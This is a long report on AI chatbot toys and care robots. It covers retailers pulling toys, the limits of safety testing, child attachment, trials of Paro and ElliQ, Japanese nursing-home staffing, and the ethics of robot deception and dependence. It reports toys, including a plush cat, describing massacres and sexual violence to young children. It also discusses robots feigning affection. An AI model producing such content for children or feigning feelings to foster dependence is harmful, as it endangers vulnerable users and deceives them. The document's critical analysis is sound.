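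Shops reacted more strongly in late 2026. NBC News found that a plush cat from Contixo, advertised for "safe roleplay" from the age of three, described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling it online. On 23 November, more than 155 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, many promoted for three-year-olds but with age settings of 16 to 18.

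By 3 December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, according to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy standards. Giella reports that Amazon had not explained how approval would work and that eBay had not done the same. New York and California have gone further and temporarily banned some of these toys.

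Amazon removed Miko and Curio as well as Alilo and GoLabs, so the removals included toys that had done relatively well in PIRG's tests and toys that had done badly. If Amazon is mainly worried about explicit content, that seems unfair to Miko, which says PIRG named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails. The removals make more sense if Amazon is worried about attachment or privacy, since better guardrails do little about either. Amazon will have to decide which of these its approval process checks, and makers can't design for that process until Amazon tells them.

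### How much the tests can show

One explicit conversation proves that a toy's guardrails can fail, which is serious in a toy for three-year-olds, but it doesn't show how often they fail in ordinary play. The testers were adults who were looking for failures and knew how to produce them, and Murray and colleagues say a child would be unlikely to ask some of the testers' questions in the same way.

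A good result is also weaker evidence than it looks. The toys give different answers to the same question, and the maker can change the model overnight. Suppose researchers recorded 1,000 ordinary conversations between children and a toy and heard nothing dangerous. A standard rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that would still be plausible, with 95 per cent confidence:

Highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of conversations = 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 per cent.

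If 100,000 children each had one conversation a day with the toy, that rate would mean 300 dangerous conversations a day. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a few adults testing a popular toy for a week can't establish that it is safe. The makers could assess its safety much better, because they may hold records of millions of real conversations. An independent researcher using those records would be reading what children say in private, and so would need strict limits on access, or families who had volunteered.

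Some failures occur even when nobody is trying to defeat the guardrails. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as the name of a violent video game and began talking about it. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* describes a BBC investigation in which a teddy bear was asked how babies are made and replied that it couldn't help with killing babies. Small children speak less clearly than adult testers, so mistakes like this may be more common at home than in tests, though they are probably less harmful than an hour of explicit conversation. A sensible test would include recordings of three-year-olds' speech as well as an adult's attempts to defeat the guardrails.

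Testing a toy's answers also cannot show how the toy affects a child over several years. Fairplay argues that AI toys create false trust and displace the human contact that young children need, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Experiments with robots have measured trust, but displacement depends on what the child would otherwise be doing, which the toy's answers cannot reveal.

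### Could a robot nanny damage attachment?

The Sharkeys made the most serious version of the argument about displacement in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010). They were concerned about robots that could keep a small child safe and occupied for many hours, so that busy parents came to rely on them. Psychologists use "attachment" for the bond that leads a frightened baby to seek out a particular person. The Sharkeys' argument runs roughly as follows:

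1. A baby becomes securely attached to a carer who notices its signals and responds to them suitably.
2. Robots can't do this well enough.
3. So a child left almost entirely in a robot's care could fail to form a secure attachment, with lasting effects on its development.

There is no direct evidence of how being raised by a robot affects a child, because no robot has ever brought one up. Researchers could not ethically assign babies to robots as an experiment. They could follow families who choose to use robots heavily, but those families might also differ from others in income, stress or working hours. The effects could take years to appear, and today's AI toys are too new for anyone to have followed their first users through childhood.

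Some of the indirect evidence comes from children who had too little human care. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian institutions either to foster families or to the usual care. This was defensible because foster care was likely to be better than the care they already had. At three and a half, 49 per cent of the foster group were securely attached, compared with 18 per cent of the others. The institutions fed and housed the children, but staff changed constantly and had little time for each child.

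Harry Harlow's experiments on monkeys in the 1950s were crueller, but they are closer to what a robot carer might do. Baby monkeys clung to a dummy covered in cloth, even when a wire dummy supplied the milk. Those raised with only dummies later behaved very abnormally with other monkeys. So an infant may become attached to an artificial carer that can't do a parent's job, and this attachment doesn't prove that the infant is doing well.

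Toddlers can grow fond of robots. Fumihide Tanaka, Aaron Cicourel and Javier Movellan (2007) put a small humanoid called QRIO in a nursery class for 45 sessions over five months. The toddlers came to touch it much as they touched each other. But the robot was a playmate in a room with teachers, and nothing in the study suggests that it weakened any child's bond with a parent.

This evidence supports the Sharkeys' conclusion if a robot provides nearly all of a baby's care. It is much less relevant to a robot that looks after a child for part of the day. A large American study by the NICHD Early Child Care Research Network (1997) found that time in ordinary childcare did not by itself make babies less securely attached to their mothers. The risk rose when long hours or poor care were combined with a less responsive mother. Those babies had human carers, however, so the result can't show that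 a few hours with a robot would be harmless. Joanna Bryson replied to the Sharkeys in *Why robot nannies probably won't do much psychological damage* (2010), and the title's cautious claim seems about right for limited use.

The second premise is also out of date. A robot with a language model can respond to a four-year-old far better than any machine could in 2010. But attachment begins before a baby can talk, and it depends on things like picking up a crying child and telling this baby's hungry cry from its tired one. Better conversation does little to help with that. It might even make the problem worse for older children, if parents assume that a robot that talks fluently is also attentive.

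In testimony to the US Senate that Murray and colleagues quote, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein said that bots that interfere with the bond between young children and their carers have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". A toy doesn't interfere with a bond merely by being in the room. To find out whether it does interfere, researchers could ask families to record what the toy replaces. A girl's bond with her father is unlikely to weaken if she spends an hour with a talking rabbit instead of watching television, but it might if the rabbit tells her bedtime story every night instead of him.

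## What do robots do for older people and people with disabilities?

An older woman with a care robot could spend less time with her carers, just as a child whose talking rabbit takes over the bedtime story could spend less time with her father. In paragraph 32 of its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament called human contact a fundamental part of care and warned that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care. But in the same paragraph it suggested that robots could take over routine tasks and give staff more time for diagnosis and treatment.

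Researchers have studied what robots do for their users much more thoroughly than how robots affect human contact. The robot they know best is Paro, a mechanical baby seal.

### A robot seal, switched on and switched off

In the most informative trial of Paro, Moyle, Jones and colleagues recruited 415 residents with dementia, with an average age of about 85, from 28 Australian care homes (*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, 2017). They randomly assigned whole homes rather than individual residents, so that people in one group would not come across another group's seals.

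In nine homes, 138 residents had Paro, a robotic seal, for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents had the same sessions with a Paro that had its robotic functions turned off. The other 137 residents, in nine homes, had their usual care. In each session, an assistant followed a short script to hand over the seal, left the resident to do whatever they liked with it, and came back to collect it.

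The trial is especially useful because it compared Paro with a switched-off seal as well as with usual care. A soft, heavy object on the lap may be comforting whether or not it moves, and so may a visit from a friendly assistant. The comparison with usual care measures these effects together with those of the robotics, so the switched-off seal is needed to isolate what the robotics add.

The researchers then coded videos of the residents, and care staff filled in a questionnaire about agitation. The table shows the results over the ten weeks in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small by convention.

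| Outcome | Paro and the switched-off seal | Paro and usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | Paro better by 0.61 | Not applicable |
| Talking to the seal | Paro better by 0.29 | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | Paro better by 0.20 |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Paro better by 0.12 |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

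Paro held residents' attention better than a toy did, but it did not clearly make them happier or calmer. Holding their attention has some value, because these residents spent most of their time sitting, wandering, lying down or asleep. The estimate for pleasure favoured Paro, so the trial can't rule out a small advantage. That advantage was clear in the first week but not by the fifth, which suggests that some of it came from novelty. Five weeks after the sessions ended, almost no benefit of any kind remained.

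A few residents became angry during sessions with Paro, the robotic seal. Some disliked having an activity interrupted, some objected when other residents kept handling the seal, and some were upset when the assistant took it away. Moyle and colleagues treat this anger as a possible side effect. They conclude that a home with little money could use a soft toy instead, and that homes should use Paro when staff are busy, not to replace them.

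Other studies of Paro have been more encouraging. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a systematic review of whether such devices both make users happier and save carers work, found seven studies in which Paro significantly improved wellbeing. But according to Moyle and colleagues, in earlier studies a person encouraged residents to engage with the seal, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from that person.

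That may be a reason to use Paro alongside a person rather than not at all. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes group sessions led by trained nurses, in which people with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and used fewer psychiatric drugs. It also reports that residents with milder dementia and less agitation gained more from Paro. This is a problem for care homes, which probably most want help with their most agitated residents.

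Even a clear effect can be hard to judge. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, another review, reports that among residents in the Australian trial who wore armbands to measure their movements, those with Paro had a greater reduction in steps by day and at night. Walking less is good for a resident who paces until he is exhausted, but bad for one who hardly walks.

### ElliQ and the 95 per cent

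ElliQ, a lamp-like talking robot, can ask how someone slept, suggest games and offer to ring relatives. In May 2022 New York State announced that it would give more than 800 of the robots to older residents. The acting director of the state's Office for the Aging later said that the programme had reduced loneliness by 95 per cent, according to WAMC (2023).

The figure in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) comes from 107 people who had used the robot for at least 30 days, so it leaves out anyone who stopped sooner. It most likely means that 95 per cent of them reported feeling less lonely, not that their loneliness fell by 95 per cent. Nobody compared them with similar people who had no robot.

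Broadbent and colleagues describe a larger survey of ElliQ users in the United States and Canada, some of whom were also in the New York group. Of 278 people approached, 173 answered, and 80 per cent of those agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. If none of the people who didn't answer felt less lonely, the share would be:

0.80 × 173 ÷ 278 = 50 per cent.

The true share is probably somewhere between the two, because those who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't.

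ElliQ also asked the survey questions itself. Children in the Robovie experiment were too polite to correct a robot about their own shoes, and an 85-year-old may be just as reluctant to tell a companion robot that it hasn't helped. Dor Skuler, the chief executive of the company that makes ElliQ, co-wrote the article. He and his co-authors do mention the risk of non-response bias and call for randomised trials.

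Public funding for ElliQ has begun without such trials. Washington State's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, began to pay for the robot in 2026, according to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026). Skuler also co-wrote this article, which states that no long-term datasets on older people's use of AI tools exist yet. In October 2026 the University of Texas Medical Branch was still recruiting older people for a study of how ElliQ might help them manage their health at home (UTMB, 2026).

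Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ's distinctive habit of starting conversations surprised or annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* describes similar complaints about other robots that speak first. Older people found them rude, intrusive or patronising, or felt that they threatened their independence. A lonely person might welcome being asked about lunch, but someone else might feel checked up on.

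### Do companion robots make people less lonely?

On average, older people report less loneliness after they get a robot. *Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies, puts the reduction at 0.59 standard deviations. But only eight of those studies had a control group. Control groups matter here because people often join a study when they feel especially lonely, and some would have felt better a few months later without a robot. The average reduction in the eight controlled studies was larger, at 0.88, but their results varied so much that the real effect could be anything from very large to roughly zero.

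Newer studies have equally mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people who lived alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression all improved in the robot group compared with the others. Some groups of people who used Hyodol, another robot for older people, became less lonely and depressed, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

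It can also be hard to tell what a robot study is testing. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a trial of 73 lonely people who lived alone in Tokyo and nearby areas. They were randomly assigned either to four weeks with a small humanoid robot called BOCCO emo or to a control group. The robot reminded them of daily tasks, but it also carried messages to and from relatives and human operators, who were available around the clock. Any benefit from such a robot therefore comes partly from human company. That may be a very good use of a robot, but it isn't evidence that software can replace the operators.

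A much longer study has begun in China, where researchers plan to put robots in 300 to 500 homes and follow the users and their relationships with other people for three years (Zhejiang Online, 2026). Thirty homes in Hangzhou joined in August. After a month, most of the older people there preferred to think of their robot as a partner with some ideas of its own rather than an appliance. But the talking robot sometimes misunderstood regional accents, and people who got irrelevant answers used it less. A chess robot with a small arm was more popular, perhaps because it is easier to enjoy a machine's company when it gives you something definite to do.

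### Lifting, walking and eating

Physical help is easier to assess than companionship, because it is clear whether a person can drink a glass of water without calling someone, but it is harder to build. In June 2026, ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* described helpful, lifelike home robots as still mostly a "pipe dream". Most of the robots in use do one job.

Lifting robots help carers at least as much as the people being lifted. Some are machines on wheels that lift a person from a bed to a chair, and others are powered frames that the carer wears. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2020 survey of more than 700 managers of Japanese nursing homes. About 86 per cent agreed that wearable lifting robots reduce physical strain on staff, and about 88 per cent said the same of non-wearable ones. The managers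 were not lifting or being lifted themselves, so residents should also be asked whether being lifted this way hurts.

In Japanese care homes, robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls, according to a summary of the research for the Cato Institute. The robots may be at fault, or residents may fall more because they walk more. A woman who never leaves her chair can't fall while walking. If a robot helps her walk for an hour a day, she may fall more often even if each step is safer than before. A care home that counted only falls would take the robot away, so it should also measure how far residents walk and ask them whether the extra freedom is worth the added risk of falling.

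Feeding robots must get food onto a fork and bring the fork to a moving mouth. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, a 2019 study, tested one with eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), also operated it to feed himself at home. The researchers judged the robot safe and easy to use.

Tests of assistive robots often include very few disabled people. *Learning Sequential Acquisition Policies for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2023) compares ratings from 49 people without mobility impairments and three people with them. Both groups liked the robot, but the three rated it slightly lower on practicality and on whether they would use it again. Ratings from three people can't prove much, but they were the only participants who might soon need the robot. The researchers also had not yet dealt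 with involuntary head movements, which could cause the fork to injure the person being fed.

### Why many disabled people prefer to steer

A robotic arm mounted on a wheelchair lets someone with little use of their hands open a door, pick up a phone or scratch their nose. Steering it is slow because the user has to keep switching modes. The arm can move in three directions, turn its hand in three ways and open or close its fingers, but a joystick controls only two or three of these seven movements at a time. Laura Herlant and colleagues (2016) found that even people without disabilities spent about a sixth of their time switching modes when they used such an arm for everyday tasks.

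In a study by Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues (2012), people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm that either worked by itself or followed their step-by-step directions. The arm took much less effort to use when it worked by itself, but the people who directed it were more satisfied.

Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) found that people with mobility impairments did not prefer a feeding robot with partial autonomy to one with less autonomy. They preferred to give the robot spoken commands when eating alone and to use a screen when eating with friends, presumably because they did not want to interrupt the conversation.

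People have several good reasons to keep steering the robot themselves. The robot may guess wrongly, and a person who is already in control can correct it before the cup tips over. Some choices, such as which strawberry to eat first, are too small to explain but still pleasant to make. Someone who depends on others for most physical things may also enjoy doing one of them. It is also reasonable for a disabled person to prefer an arm that feeds them while they talk.

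In shared control, the person chooses the goal or direction and the software handles the fiddly movements. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), a study of such a system with people who have limited use of their arms, stresses that users need to know what the robotic arm is about to do. A sudden movement towards the user's face is alarming, even if the robot is only fetching their glasses.

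How the robot behaves between tasks matters too. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) asked people with paralysis how fast a kitchen robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should report what it was doing. It aimed to let them answer in ordinary words, which a language model would turn into settings, instead of working through a long series of comparisons. This seems a sensible use of a language model in a robot, because a person who tires after ten minutes of questions can't spend an hour adjusting settings.

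### Staff and residents in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade because it is short of carers, so it offers the best evidence of their effects across a whole sector. In 2017, 26 per cent of nursing homes in a national sample had at least one. The most common kind, in 15 per cent of homes, monitored whether a resident had got out of bed, fallen or needed help. Many of these monitors are robots only in a loose sense, since they mostly detect events and send alerts.

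Larger homes and those with a human resources manager were more likely to buy robots, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots and others few or none, apparently for reasons that had little to do with local staffing. If homes in prefectures that planned more subsidies had both more robots and more staff, the extra staff were probably due to the robots, provided that the subsidies did not affect staffing in any other way.

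By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28 per cent and the number of nurses by 39 per cent. All the increase was among workers on temporary, part-time or otherwise flexible contracts. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

The first two figures are hard to accept at face value. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28 per cent increase means about 12 more people. The subsidy usually covered half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, which seems a small amount to produce so large an increase. A simple comparison found only 3 to 8 per cent more staff in homes with robots than in homes without them. The survey also counted workers rather than hours, and two part-time workers may have replaced one full-time worker, so it is unclear how many extra hours of care residents received.

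*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), by the same economists, reports a more modest pattern in surveys from 2020 and 2022. When a home doubled its monitoring robots, it had about 3 per cent more caregiving staff, or roughly one more person. Pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying too long in one position, fell by 26 per cent after homes adopted robots, according to ITIF (2024), an American think tank. Falls at night dropped by 7 per cent, and homes used restraints less.

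These later results are correlations, so better managers might explain some of them. Higher staffing probably does not explain the reduction in restraint. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, a study of more than 1,000 Japanese homes, found fewer ulcers in homes with more staff per resident, but no link between staffing and restraint. If robots do reduce restraint, a more likely explanation is that nurses who are alerted when a resident climbs out of bed have less reason to stop residents from getting up.

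The anthropologist James Wright formed a much less favourable impression of robots at a Japanese care home. His *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes how staff there tried three of them. They stopped using Hug, a lifting machine, within days because it took too long to wheel from room to room and suited few residents. Paro, a robot seal, was more popular, but one resident kept trying to pull off its fur and another refused to eat or go to bed without it, so staff had to watch over the seal as well. Pepper, a humanoid, was supposed to lead exercise classes, but residents joined in only if a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements.

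These robots gave staff new things to carry, charge, clean and supervise, instead of freeing them to talk to residents. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite reviews that found robots created work because they had technical faults, needed maintenance and required staff to help residents use them.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A home might hire more people because its robots make extra work or because they make the job more attractive, and counting staff can't distinguish between the two. The improvement in retention favours the second explanation, since people seldom stay longer in a job that has become harder. But Wright studied one home closely, and most of its robots needed somebody beside them, whereas a bed monitor works while the nurse is elsewhere. A manager deciding what to buy should probably ask how many minutes of staff time each robot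 needs per shift, and doubt any salesperson's claim that it needs none.

### Missed falls and constant watching

A robot that watches for falls can leave people less safe if they rely on it too much. Suppose a home robot detects 90 per cent of falls, and an older woman falls three times a year. Over two years she would have six falls. If each detection is independent, the chance that the robot misses at least one of them is:

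1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 per cent.

These figures are illustrative. The robot still detects most of her falls, which is a clear improvement if nothing else changes. But suppose her daughter used to ring every evening and now rings only on Sundays because the robot is there. If the robot misses a fall on Monday, the woman might lie on the floor for days, whereas with the evening calls her daughter would have found out within hours. If the manufacturer published how often the robot misses a fall, it would help the daughter decide whether to keep ringing every evening.

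Published studies so far report more worry about collisions with robots than injuries from them. But most trials of companion robots used machines that stay on a table or a lap, such as ElliQ and Paro, and can't run into anybody. Their safety record doesn't show how safe a humanoid that carries a kettle would be, and robots like that have barely entered homes.

Monitoring can also be harmful in itself. A resident who is no longer restrained at night may instead have a sensor monitoring her bed. Most people would probably prefer the sensor to restraints, but she should know it is there, and a camera invades her privacy far more than a pressure pad under the mattress.

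A companion robot at home can collect much more information than whether someone has fallen. One such robot, ElliQ, has a camera and a microphone, estimates its user's mood from their interactions and can produce a weekly report for a doctor. Under the company's ethical code, which Berlinger and colleagues analyse, the robot will share data only with the user's explicit permission. This is a good rule, but the company wrote it and can change it. The talking robot in the Hangzhou project collects less. It records no video or faces and doesn't keep full conversations, and the researchers mainly count how often people use it.

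A user's permission also ends when they die, which few people plan for. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) describes research by Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, who is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot and its owner's secrets after the owner dies. For example, a widow might be glad for her son to inherit her recorded memories of her late husband, but not her complaints about him as a son.

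### Does a robot replace human visits?

The most direct evidence for the Parliament's fear is a Japanese government survey, cited by Eggleston and colleagues, in which 32 per cent of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often because of the robots.

It is less clear what the residents lost. A nurse who checks at three in the morning that a man is breathing may wake him, and he may be happier without the visit. But a nurse who looks in at seven in the evening may stay to chat, and for some residents that is the longest conversation of the day. The survey counted both as visits. A home could keep the social visits by using the monitor only at night, or by requiring staff to spend the time they save with residents.

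According to the Kellogg Institute, Lee argues that robots shift carers towards work that involves "human touch, empathy and dexterity". This is plausible, but the studies measured staffing, tasks, ulcers and restraint rather than time spent in conversation. In Wright's care home, staff spent that time on the robots instead.

Robots can also bring people together. In a New Zealand trial by Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013), care home residents who had sessions with Paro became less lonely than those who did other activities. More residents joined in conversations about the robot seal than about the home's dog. Among ElliQ users, 80 per cent felt less lonely with the robot, but only 56 per cent agreed that it helped them connect with other people, so some seem to have got company mainly from the robot itself.

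ElliQ's designers say they try to keep the robot from replacing human contact. Under their "Human Connection First" principle, it limits how often it approaches the user each day and suggests contact with other people, such as by offering to ring a friend. The idea is good and easy to test. Researchers could count visits and calls in homes with and without the robot, for a month before it arrives and a year afterwards. They should include calls from relatives as well as calls from the user, because relatives may ring less often once the robot is there, even though it can prompt the user to ring them.

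Relatives and staff may respond differently to the same robot. A son who lives three hours away might call more often if the robot makes video calls easy. A local authority with a tight budget might cut daily visits to three a week because the robot is there. The scoping review on loneliness describes interviews in London and Osaka in which older people liked the idea of a companion robot but worried that it would replace human contact.

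For some disabled people, however, less contact is the purpose of using a robot. According to the study of adaptive control, people with motor impairments want more privacy and more time alone. In an economic study, Véronique Maheu and colleagues (2011) estimated that the JACO wheelchair arm could reduce the time users need from carers by 41 per cent. Under the Parliament's paragraph, that would count as lost human contact, and some of it might be. But a man who needs help with every drink has a lot of contact he did not choose, and an arm that lets him drink without help gives him more choice about whom he sees and why.

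## Is it wrong to let someone become attached to a machine?

Companion robots, unlike a robotic arm that helps a man drink, usually seem fond of their users, which is partly why people become attached to them. Mady Delvaux, who drafted the European Parliament's 2017 resolution, objected to this. In EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*, an interview from the day of the committee vote, she said that robots might appear to show empathy but could not feel it. People could depend on a robot for physical tasks, but "should never think that a robot loves you or feels your sadness". She wanted people to be constantly reminded that robots are not human, and she did not want robots to look like people.

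Delvaux worried that people who become attached to a machine believe something false, and also that they come to depend on it. Either can happen without the other. A widower may know that his robot feels nothing and still be unable to spend an evening without it, while a small girl may be sure that her toy loves her but lose interest in it within days.

### Comfort that rests on a mistake

The best-known argument about false belief comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, criticised the idea of giving robot pets to lonely older people. Sony was then advertising its robot dog AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, extended the criticism to care robots. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

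1. A companion robot makes people much happier only if they believe, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares about them.
2. Robots don't care about anyone.
3. People want to be loved, and merely believing that someone loves them doesn't give them what they want.
4. So this happiness doesn't make their lives better, and the false belief may harm them.
5. It is therefore wrong to give people such a robot if you intend or expect them to form that belief.

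Few people would dispute premise 2 when the robot is a mechanical seal. Sparrow accepts that there would presumably be nothing wrong with befriending robots if they ever had real personalities.

Premise 1 is much weaker, because most owners know that their robot is a machine. Sparrow replies that if they really love it as they would love an animal, they must have mistaken subconscious beliefs. This makes the premise almost impossible to test, since any affection counts as evidence of a delusion. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno draws instead on the philosophy of fiction. People cry over characters in novels without believing they exist, and they may feel affection for a robot in a similar way.

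There is some evidence for each side. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a tension in people who know that a chatbot is a program but still attribute intentions to it. That fits Sparrow's account, although people can also treat a machine as if it had intentions without believing that it does. But residents in the Australian trial of Paro showed no clear difference in pleasure between the working seal and a switched-off one. If their pleasure had come mainly from thinking that the seal responded to them with affection, the working seal should have given them more.

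Sparrow and Sparrow also consider people who enjoy a robot without being deluded about it. They compare this to an interesting view from a window, which is better than no view but a poor substitute for company. They may well be right, but that doesn't make it wrong to give someone such a robot, just as it isn't wrong to give an old man a room with a view.

Premise 3 relies on a thought experiment by Robert Nozick about a machine that simulates a wonderful life. In Sparrow's version, a family connects its bedridden grandparents to a machine that makes them believe they are skiing and going to dances. The grandparents are overjoyed, but few people would think the family had treated them well.

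The example shows that people want more than pleasant experiences, but not that a pleasant experience is worthless if it rests on a mistake. Sparrow and Sparrow agree that, other things being equal, it is better to be happy than sad. The grandparents also give up the rest of their lives for the illusion, whereas someone who strokes a robot seal for a quarter of an hour gives up only that time. The argument is more convincing when a false belief leads someone to give up something real, as when a man turns down his sister's invitation to lunch because he thinks his robot would be lonely.

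### Pretence, and who is responsible for it

If a girl tells her father that her doll is hungry and he offers it a biscuit, neither deceives the other, because both are pretending and either can stop. This suggests testing whether a robot's user can also stop pretending. A woman with dementia might joke about her robot seal in the morning and worry in the evening that nobody has fed it. By then she is no longer pretending, even though the robot and the staff have behaved the same way all day.

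It is also unclear who deceives her if the maker says plainly that the seal is a machine. Sparrow thinks that selling a robot may be wrong if the maker can foresee that people will form attachments based on false beliefs, even if it doesn't intend this. That standard seems too strict, because some people with dementia predictably take ordinary dolls for babies, and it would be odd to blame the manufacturers.

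Labelling a robot as a machine isn't enough to prevent deception. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a robot's appearance and behaviour can create an illusion of sentience, which can lead people to trust it too much or use it for care it can't provide. If the leaflet calls the robot a machine but the robot says every evening that it has missed its owner, the maker is repeatedly contradicting its own leaflet. A carer who hands a resident a silent toy and says "he's been asking for you" is also deceiving them. It seems fair to hold makers responsible for what their robots say and do, and carers for what they add.

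### A woman who is calmer with a robot seal

Suppose an 86-year-old woman with dementia cries most afternoons but stops when she has a robot seal on her lap. Some days she calls it a toy, and other days she thinks it is alive and needs her.

The Sparrows think the seal is harmless on days when she treats it as a toy. But when she believes it is alive, the care home has wronged her if it expected her to make that mistake. Sparrow's weak duty to see the world accurately hardly applies to her because she can't help being mistaken, so any fault lies with other people.

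Sparrow and Sparrow also propose asking older people through a deliberative poll, in which a representative group would question experts and compare robots with realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer. The Sparrows expect such a group to reject most care robots. But if well-informed 70-year-olds said they would want the seal in this woman's situation, it would be hard to argue that the home was disrespecting her.

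Other researchers doubt that treating robots as humanlike is a mistake, and according to *Social Robots and Society*, some consider it useful or fitting. Mark Coeckelbergh (2018) compares such technology to stage magic, in which the magician and the audience create the illusion together. On this view, the important questions are how the performance goes and who has power over it. A tired nurse who smiles at the woman is performing too. If the seal comforts her and staff take it away when she loses interest, the performance is going well. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because on her worse days the woman, unlike the audience at a magic show, doesn't know that she is watching a trick.

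John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of robot deception: about the outside world, about feelings or abilities the robot lacks, and about abilities it has but conceals. A seal that whimpers when the woman puts it down suggests a feeling it lacks. Danaher doesn't regard this as real deception, because behaviour is our main evidence of anyone's feelings, and a robot that consistently behaves as if it had a feeling meets the same standard. This argument is stronger for a sophisticated robot than for a seal with a few responses. Danaher is more concerned about concealment. If the seal secretly recorded the woman's conversations, its maker would have betrayed her, however much she enjoyed its company.

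Amanda Sharkey (2014) asks how robots affect older people's dignity. Because people disagree about what dignity is, she turns to the capabilities approach, which compares what people are actually able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes health, emotions, play and relationships. The seal may help the woman to play and, if her neighbours come over to see it, to talk to people. It may also harm her if the staff start talking to her as if she were a toddler. On this view, her false belief matters mainly because of such effects. But the list doesn't rank the capabilities, so we can't use it to decide whether the seal does her more good than harm if she becomes calmer but everyone treats her as a child.

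Shannon Vallor (2011) argues that caring for someone teaches patience and empathy, which carers may lose the chance to develop if they rely on robots. A daughter who hands over a robot seal whenever her mother cries may never learn to sit with her. Vallor accepts that robots can also support carers, since an exhausted daughter learns little except resentment. An hour's rest while her mother strokes the seal might make her kinder. The argument has a limit, because nobody should be left in distress to help a carer become more patient.

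Under most of these accounts, the seal is acceptable as long as it adds to good human care, but they differ on other cases. If the daughter halves her visits because the seal works so well, Sharkey, Vallor and the Sparrows all have reason to object, but Danaher's account of deception provides no grounds for objection. If the seal contains a hidden microphone, Danaher has the clearest objection. If the only change is that the woman becomes certain the seal loves her, the Sparrows are the most likely to say that the home has wronged her.

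That last verdict is hard to accept, because taking the seal away would make her cry again without giving her any truth she could use. But the Sparrows' argument does limit how the home should use the seal. Staff shouldn't tell her that it has missed her, and if she asks whether it is alive, they should say it is a robot.

### Dependence without deception

People can depend on a robot even if they have no illusions about it. Dependence is not wrong in itself, since people also depend on wheelchairs and spouses. It becomes wrong when a company encourages it and then exploits it, or does not prepare for the day the robot stops working.

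Most of the evidence on emotional dependence comes from adults who use chatbots. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 14.8 per cent of participants reported at least one of five symptoms of dependence at the end of the study. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Most adults therefore probably don't become dependent in a few weeks, but this is little reassurance about a child or a person with dementia who lives with a robot for years.

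People who become attached can be badly hurt when a companion changes. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who complained to an AI companion that it used to send "messages, gifts, flowers, and poems" and no longer did.

The maker of a companion machine has power over users who are attached to it. No rival sells the same companion with the same memories, so an attached user may pay far more than the service would otherwise be worth. Customers of a streaming service that doubles its price, by comparison, can leave for a rival with similar films. When the companion's software runs on the maker's servers, the maker can also change its personality overnight, and the user can't keep the old version.

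The maker's greatest power is to end the service. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that such an ending has no equivalent among living things. It is sudden, total and happens to every user at once, with no illness or gradual loss of contact beforehand. Other people may also dismiss the user's grief.

Paro works without a server, so its maker can't do this to the woman with the seal. The care home has that power instead, because it decides when to take the seal away.

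### The closure of Moxie's maker

Moxie was a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10, with an animated face and big green eyes. The American company Embodied launched it in 2020 to help children practise skills such as taking turns and making eye contact. It cost $799 and used a language model that ran on remote servers.

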